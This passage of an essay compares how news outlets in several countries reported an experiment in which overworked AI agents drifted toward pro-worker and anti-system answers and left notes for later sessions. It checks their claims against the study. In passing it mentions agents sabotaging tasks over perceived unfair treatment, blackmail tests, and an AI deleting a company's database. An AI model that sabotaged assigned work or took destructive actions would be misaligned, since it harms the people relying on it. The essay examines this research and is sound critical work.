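Two Spanish-language accounts of the experiment were very different. Infobae, an Argentine news site with readers across Latin America, published one on 12 March with Fortune's copyright line at the bottom. It gave the number of sessions, named all three models and explained why the researchers had published on Substack. It also reported that repeated rejection had affected the agents more than unfair pay or rude managers had.

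Infobae concluded that replacing people with artificial agents revives the old conflict between labour and capital in new forms rather than ending it. The researchers had suggested much the same in their post, so Latin American politics is not needed to explain Infobae's conclusion.

que.es' *Maltrataron a agentes de IA y estos se volvieron marxistas* ("They mistreated AI agents and the agents turned Marxist"), published in Spain on 23 May 2026, described a "handful" of agents that formed something like an improvised union inside a server. The only model it named was Claude Sonnet 4.5. It said the agents passed one another hidden files with advice on surviving digital dismissal, which is much more conspiratorial than the follow-up with notes files supports.

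que.es did not name an English source, but it quoted the Claude tweet and, like in.gr, mentioned the blackmail tests, so it probably relied on Wired or on a site that had copied Wired. Its own contribution was a "Hype-O-Meter", on which the story scored 7.5 out of 10. The writer ruled out a general strike by AI the next day, but warned that a badly designed system would answer with a digital *Communist Manifesto*, "and rightly so". The practical advice was less radical. If an agent sabotages tasks because it detects unfair treatment, que.es argued, the owner has a logistical problem, not a philosophical one.

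Two German outlets also covered the story. In May, the technology magazine t3n published *ChatGPT, Claude und Gemini* (2026), with a headline about agents becoming Marxists "under adverse working conditions". The article introduced the subject with examples of how much work people now hand to agents, including running cafés.

The English edition of the gaming site Mein-MMO had the more confusing headline. An AI system translated the edition from German and rendered *Tarifverhandlungen*, or collective bargaining over wages and conditions, as "tariff negotiations", which suggests talks about import duties. The correct term appears further down, where Mein-MMO assures readers that asking ChatGPT for a recipe won't lead to collective bargaining.

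Mein-MMO credited both Substack and Wired, and quoted Hall on changes that persist over several sessions. It added its own recommendation that businesses give agents a way to refuse tasks, arguing that agents could otherwise get stuck in loops of pointless repetition and behave unpredictably. It also linked to a story about an AI that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The overwork experiment did not test whether a right to refuse would help, but it would be sensible to test this in a later version.

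### National politics or the English source

A report's content depended more on how the story reached it from English than on the country where it appeared. Some details were only in certain English-language articles, so their presence in reports abroad indicates which articles the journalists used.

| Detail | English-language source | Where it reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% to 5% shift | Myle | LiFO |
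| Agents discussing Marxism on Moltbook | Lichtenberg | Infobae, in.gr |
| The weak effect of pay and rude managers | Lichtenberg | Infobae |
| Possible effects on hiring and insurance claims | ThePrint | Flash |
| Agents not really "turning red" | Futurism | ČT24 |
| Hall's windowless prisons | Wired | BirGün, Flash, in.gr |

The researchers' post on Free Systems included the percentages and the result on pay from the start, and was readable without a subscription. Journalists abroad still seem to have relied mainly on other news reports. The article on Beppe Grillo's blog also reported the weak effect of pay, and it drew on Fortune too.

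The three Greek sites are the best evidence that an outlet's country does not explain what it reported. All three published in the same two weeks, but only LiFO gave the size of the shift, only Flash mentioned insurance claims and only in.gr described Moltbook. By contrast, Hungary's Origo, which supported a nationalist government for years, and Turkey's BirGün, a left-wing newspaper, both reported the threats, the Claude tweet, the persona explanation and the promise of further tests. Both appear to have worked from Wired.

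in.gr had a good source in Fortune's article, but left out its finding about pay and managers and listed rude treatment among the things that made the agents complain. Editors' choices clearly matter as well, and even the choice of English article might reflect politics. A left-wing editor might prefer Futurism's for its jokes about capitalists, for example, though the sites that used it included a Czech public broadcaster, which cut its most political sentence, and Bizportal, a Serbian business site.

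Translation also changed the story in ways unrelated to politics. In English, the Claude agent complained that "merit" becomes whatever management decides. Flash translated the word as "meritocracy" and LiFO as "evaluation". In que.es, the complaint was about who gets the credit, and in Port's Estonian version it was about the agents' own worth. Only Flash's version keeps the original criticism of the idea that rewards follow merit.

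Opinion pieces discussed politics and history the most. Port's radio commentary was the most openly argued of these reports and the only one to mention the Soviet Union. The essays in Mint and The Wire also went much further into Marx than any news report did. The journalists who covered the study in Hungary and the Czech Republic were writing technology news, though a columnist there with more space might have had plenty to say about Marxism.

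## How the reports compare with the study

Most of the mistakes in the foreign coverage first appeared in English. Some came from an imprecise phrase in one news report that other journalists copied, and a few came from the researchers. The mistakes range from minor ones, such as a wrong month, to wrong explanations of why the agents' answers changed, which could lead a business to fix the wrong problem.

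### Date, status and credit

ThePrint dated the February study to May and called its results "pending publication". It also said the experiment was still going on, confusing the finished experiment with Hall's follow-up. "Pending publication" may have been a loose way of saying that no journal had printed the study, but readers could easily think that a journal was about to. Imas had told Lichtenberg in March that academics could no longer wait for journals.

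ThePrint's writer seems to have used the February post, directly or through another report, since the warning about hiring and insurance claims matches examples the researchers gave there. That makes the wrong date odd. The rest of the article is mostly a fair summary of what Hall told Wired, including the full persona explanation.

Hall said that agents questioned "the legitimacy of the system they were operating in". ThePrint quoted this correctly but also misstated it as questioning "the operational system", which Flash translated with the Greek term for a computer's operating system. The American Minervan, Montoya-Johnson's blog, made the same mistake, apparently independently, when it wrote that agents doubted "their operating systems".

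Most outlets, including Futurism, Myle, LiFO, HaberX and the Indian Express, called the work a Stanford study, though only one of its three authors works there. Blaze Media, beppegrillo.it and Mint named all three universities, but Mint later called it "the Stanford experiment". The label probably spread from Wired, which described Hall as the study's leader. The researchers' post names no leader, and Hall told Lichtenberg that Nguyen suggested giving agents different kinds of work.

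Futurism also credited Hall with a remark by Imas, that whatever was going on was "happening at more of a role-playing level", and Bizportal copied the mistake into Serbian. The wrong name does little harm, since Hall holds much the same view, but what Futurism left out matters more. Imas had given Wired a reason for the remark, that the models' weights had not changed, and had added that role-play could still have consequences. Futurism omitted both points and kept only the reassuring part.

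### How strong and how general the effect was

Knight's Wired article reported that agents "consistently adopt Marxist language and viewpoints" when forced to do crushing work. Most readers would take "consistently" to mean that nearly every agent did so, or at least that every model did.

The first reading is too strong even for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the largest effect on legitimacy, a Cohen's d of −0.6. Suppose someone picks one Sonnet agent at random from the grind condition and another from the light condition. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the probability that the grind agent expresses less faith in the system is

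P = Φ(0.6 ÷ √2) ≈ Φ(0.42) ≈ 0.66

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The grind agent would be the more sceptical of the two in about two pairs out of three. If the work made no difference, it would be one pair out of two. In the remaining third, the agent with the pleasant job would be the one with less faith in the system.

The second reading is wrong because only Sonnet became more favourable to unions and redistribution. Wired's word has some support in a narrower sense, since the researchers found effects "across the board" among the statements in their legitimacy measure, so the result did not depend on one odd question. But doubting that a system is legitimate is very different from Marxism. In the same article, Hall said only that agents were "more likely" to embrace such ideas, and Futurism kept that qualification.

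Lichtenberg made a similar mistake in Fortune, writing that the models "strongly endorsed" the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". The researchers reported only that agents endorsed it *more* strongly after grinding work than after light work. The average could rise from 3.0 to 3.3 on the 1-to-7 scale, for example, and still indicate disagreement. Blaze, citing the Telegraph, also reported that the bots supported the statement.

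Even the reports that gave numbers misapplied them. Myle gave −0.6 as the effect for agents in general, but that figure was for Sonnet, and the effects for the other models were smaller. LiFO described the 2% to 5% shift as a move towards anti-system or pro-worker positions, but the researchers gave that range when discussing legitimacy, and only Sonnet showed the pro-worker changes. Blaze described agents as "critiquing equality", which reverses the finding and is presumably a typing error.

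Myle also credited the researchers with the phrase "system skepticism", but the text of their post does not use it and calls the measure "system legitimacy". LiFO and the Indian Express both repeated the phrase as the researchers' own, which suggests that the Indian Express's editorial writer had read Gadget Review or something based on it.

Several writers exaggerated the workload. The agents in the grind condition revised a summary five or six times, but Myle wrote that agents endured "hours" of rejections, and Futurism described them as toiling "without end". The Wire complained that the conclusion was "far less revolutionary than the headlines suggest", but it also described "unrealistic workloads".

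### Threats and rude managers as the cause

The most serious error in the coverage is about what caused the models' behaviour. Wired blamed "unrelenting and meanspirited taskmasters". Futurism wrote that the models began complaining after warnings of "increasingly cruel punishments", and Bizportal turned this into a subheading that translates as "The threat of dismissal provokes resistance". HaberX and Mint also put the threats near the centre of their accounts.

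The study supports neither explanation, since the manager's tone made no big difference and the researchers did not estimate the threat's effect separately. Futurism also describes the threat incorrectly. The only threat was that the agents would be shut down and replaced, and the researchers did not describe it as growing harsher.

Mint combined the worst version of several conditions into a single job. Its agents faced unexplained rejection and threats, with "no reward" and "under increasing pressure". Few agents in the experiment had a job as bad as that. The 32 versions of the job had an average of 115 sessions each, which gives these approximate numbers:

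| Conditions combined | Versions of the job | Sessions | Share of 3,680 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grinding work | 16 | 1,840 | 50% |
| Grinding work and the threat | 8 | 920 | 25% |
| The same, with a curt manager | 4 | 460 | 12.5% |
| The same, with unequal pay | 3 | 345 | 9% |

Another 920 or so sessions combined the threat with light work, and half of the agents doing grinding work never received a threat. A reader who thinks every agent faced all of these hardships will naturally assume that each one affected the results.

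Because of this mistake, a company that relied on Futurism's account might remove the threats from its agents' instructions and leave the unexplained rejections in place. Lichtenberg and beppegrillo.it avoided the mistake by reporting that unfair pay and rude managers had mattered less than the work.

HaberX added a claim in a subheading that the AI had begun to feel worthless. The survey's six topics did not include how agents felt about themselves, and a model's complaint that nobody values its work would not show that it felt anything.

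### Tweets and messages to other agents

Wired wrote that the agents could express their feelings "by posting on X", and ThePrint and Flash repeated this. Myle wrote that a Gemini agent had "posted" its remark about collective bargaining. HaberX reported that the researchers let some agents share messages through social media apps.

After the task, the researchers "asked our agents to write tweets and op eds" about the experience. They don't mention the agents posting anything or having accounts on X. The request went to the agents as a whole, whereas HaberX's version suggests it went only to a vocal few.

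The agents were completing a writing assignment, and op-eds are supposed to express opinions. Their tweets therefore prove less than if the agents had gone on X by themselves to demand bargaining rights, which would have meant choosing both to speak in public and what to speak about. Myle's summary that they discussed collective bargaining "spontaneously" is misleading for this reason, even though the researchers gave no ideological instructions.

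The survey may also have influenced the tweets. It included questions about unions and meritocracy, and the two famous tweets are about collective bargaining and "merit". The researchers do not specify whether the agents wrote their tweets before or after the survey. If the survey came first, the agents had just read a list of political topics when they wrote the tweets. Agents in both conditions received the same questions, so comparing the words used by the two groups is still informative, much more so than quoting a single tweet.

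Accounts of the notes files were similarly misleading. ThePrint, Myle and Blaze all wrote that agents passed messages to "future versions" of themselves. The messages were in a text file read by a later session of an existing model, and deleting the file would have ended their influence. But a new version of software usually means a new release, so a reader might conclude that Sonnet 4.5's complaints would turn up in Anthropic's next model. The Greek translations show the ambiguity. Flash used *εκδοχές*, which can mean variants of the same thing, while LiFO used *εκδόσεις*, the usual word for software releases. The researchers are partly to blame, because they had written of "future re-spawned versions" themselves.

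Futurism wrote that the agents could "palm" messages to "co-workers" through a shared file system, and Bizportal and Flash also described the recipients as colleagues. Each agent's instructions placed it on a team of four, but the notes went to agents in later sessions, not to teammates. "Palm" also suggests secrecy, but the researchers had told the agents to write the notes.

ThePrint described the notes twice, first as instructions to future versions and then as a further finding that agents "were able to pass information to one another". This makes one procedure sound like two findings. The researchers built the ability to pass information into the follow-up, so it was not a finding.

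Blaze's opening was less accurate. It described the agents as advising their successors to question their "overlords", although the notes rarely mentioned politics. Later in the article, Chapados accurately quoted the researchers' instruction to the agents, so anyone who read that far could correct the opening.

### What ten reports told their readers

Whether a report gave readers the main facts matters more than its individual errors. The table shows which of ten news reports included each of four facts: how much the answers shifted, that the models differed, that the agents may have been role-playing, and that the study had not been peer reviewed.

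| Report | Size of the shift | Difference between models | Role-play | No peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg (Fortune) | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Myle (Gadget Review) | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Futurism | No | No | Yes | No |
| ThePrint | No | No | Yes | "Pending publication" |
| Blaze Media | No | In part | Yes | No |
| Flash | No | No | Yes | "Not yet officially published" |
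| LiFO | Yes | No | In part | No |
| HaberX | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bizportal | No | No | Yes | No |
| beppegrillo.it | No | In part | Yes | No |

"In part" means something different in each column. Lichtenberg, Blaze and beppegrillo.it said that Sonnet reacted most strongly but did not mention that the other two models showed no change on unions or redistribution. Myle and LiFO attributed the agents' language to patterns in their training data and said the agents were not conscious, but did not mention role-play or personas.

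No report in the table gave both the size of the shift and the difference between models. Blaze covered the Sonnet result, and LiFO gave the percentages. Wired, which many of the later articles relied on, gave neither, but it did report the role-play caveat.

Both missing facts were easy to find, since Marginal Revolution had included them in a short excerpt in February. The line under Blaze's headline, about "noticeable increases in support for redistribution", quotes the researchers' paragraph on Sonnet in the Free Systems post. The paragraph just before it contains the words "not large". Blaze also attributed the increases to "some bots", although they occurred in one model.

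Almost all the reports mentioned the role-play caveat, but almost none gave the size of the shift, probably partly because the caveat was easier to report. Hall and Imas had explained role-play to Wired in plain, quotable sentences, whereas reporters would have had to explain the Cohen's d that came with the size. A story about chatbots that only pretend to be Marxists is also still funny, while a shift of a fraction of a point in their answers would hardly be news.

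The coverage therefore gave readers reason to doubt that the agents meant what they wrote, but little reason to doubt that all the leading models had reacted strongly. The outlets' politics does not explain this. Blaze, a right-wing outlet, reported more about the difference between models than Futurism, which joked about capitalists, and a gadget site was one of only two outlets to print the percentages.

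### The authors' share in the headlines

The word "Marxist" came from the researchers. In their post it appears only in the title, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, while the subtitle refers to "preference drift". But they also spoke of Marxism in interviews, so journalists had more than the title to go on. Hall told Lichtenberg that the models "just adopt all this Marxist rhetoric", and Nguyen spoke of "how much Marxism" a model's output would express. Wired's headline dropped the title's question mark but was otherwise close to what Hall was telling reporters.

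Nguyen also described the work loosely in the Fortune interview, attributing the result to models "being asked to work for hours and hours and hours" without reward. This makes Myle's use of "hours" more understandable. Some of the emotional language also came from the authors. Their post refers to the "trauma" of grinding work, and they joked that the experiment needed no approval from an ethics board "for now".

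They also helped reporters find vivid material. Nguyen directed Lichtenberg to the agents' most striking demands, including the protest about "disposable code". This wasn't improper, since the agents did write those lines, but the examples that impress a journalist are seldom typical.

The reader who praised the notes-file finding in a comment on Imas's copy of the post also objected to the political framing. The reader accepted that the grind condition resembled exploitative work in its arbitrary rules and lack of recourse, but argued that the post wrongly treated the two as equivalent. People's class consciousness, the reader argued, depends on having a body, material interests and a need to earn money, and the agents had none of these. The objection is sound, and it helps to explain why many reporters kept the political comparison but were vague about the details of the notes.

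The researchers were responsible for much of the tone of the coverage, but for few of its factual errors. They called the raw differences "not large" in the first paragraph of their results, and said in the next two that the wider changes were Sonnet's and that treatment and pay had made no big difference. They also answered the role-play objection at some length. They were not to blame for the phrase "meanspirited taskmasters" or for a percentage that reporters left out.

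Fortune was responsible for its own headline, in which a "Marxist rebel" resentfully addressed its "masters". On its page of stories about socialism, Fortune gives the same article a milder headline, in which AI "seems to turn Marxist after overwork". This version omits the rebel and the masters but keeps the quotation about radical restructuring.

None of the three authors seems to have objected publicly to the headlines. Hall's comments to Gilson in June suggest why they might not mind much. Hall's lab wants to "speak directly to the labs and to governments", and a title that people repeat is useful for that. But an AI company that wanted to act on the study would need to know that unexplained rejection had a small effect and that the manager's manners hardly mattered, and most of the news reports left this out. A title about rejection and trust would have described the results better,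 but would almost certainly have reached fewer people.
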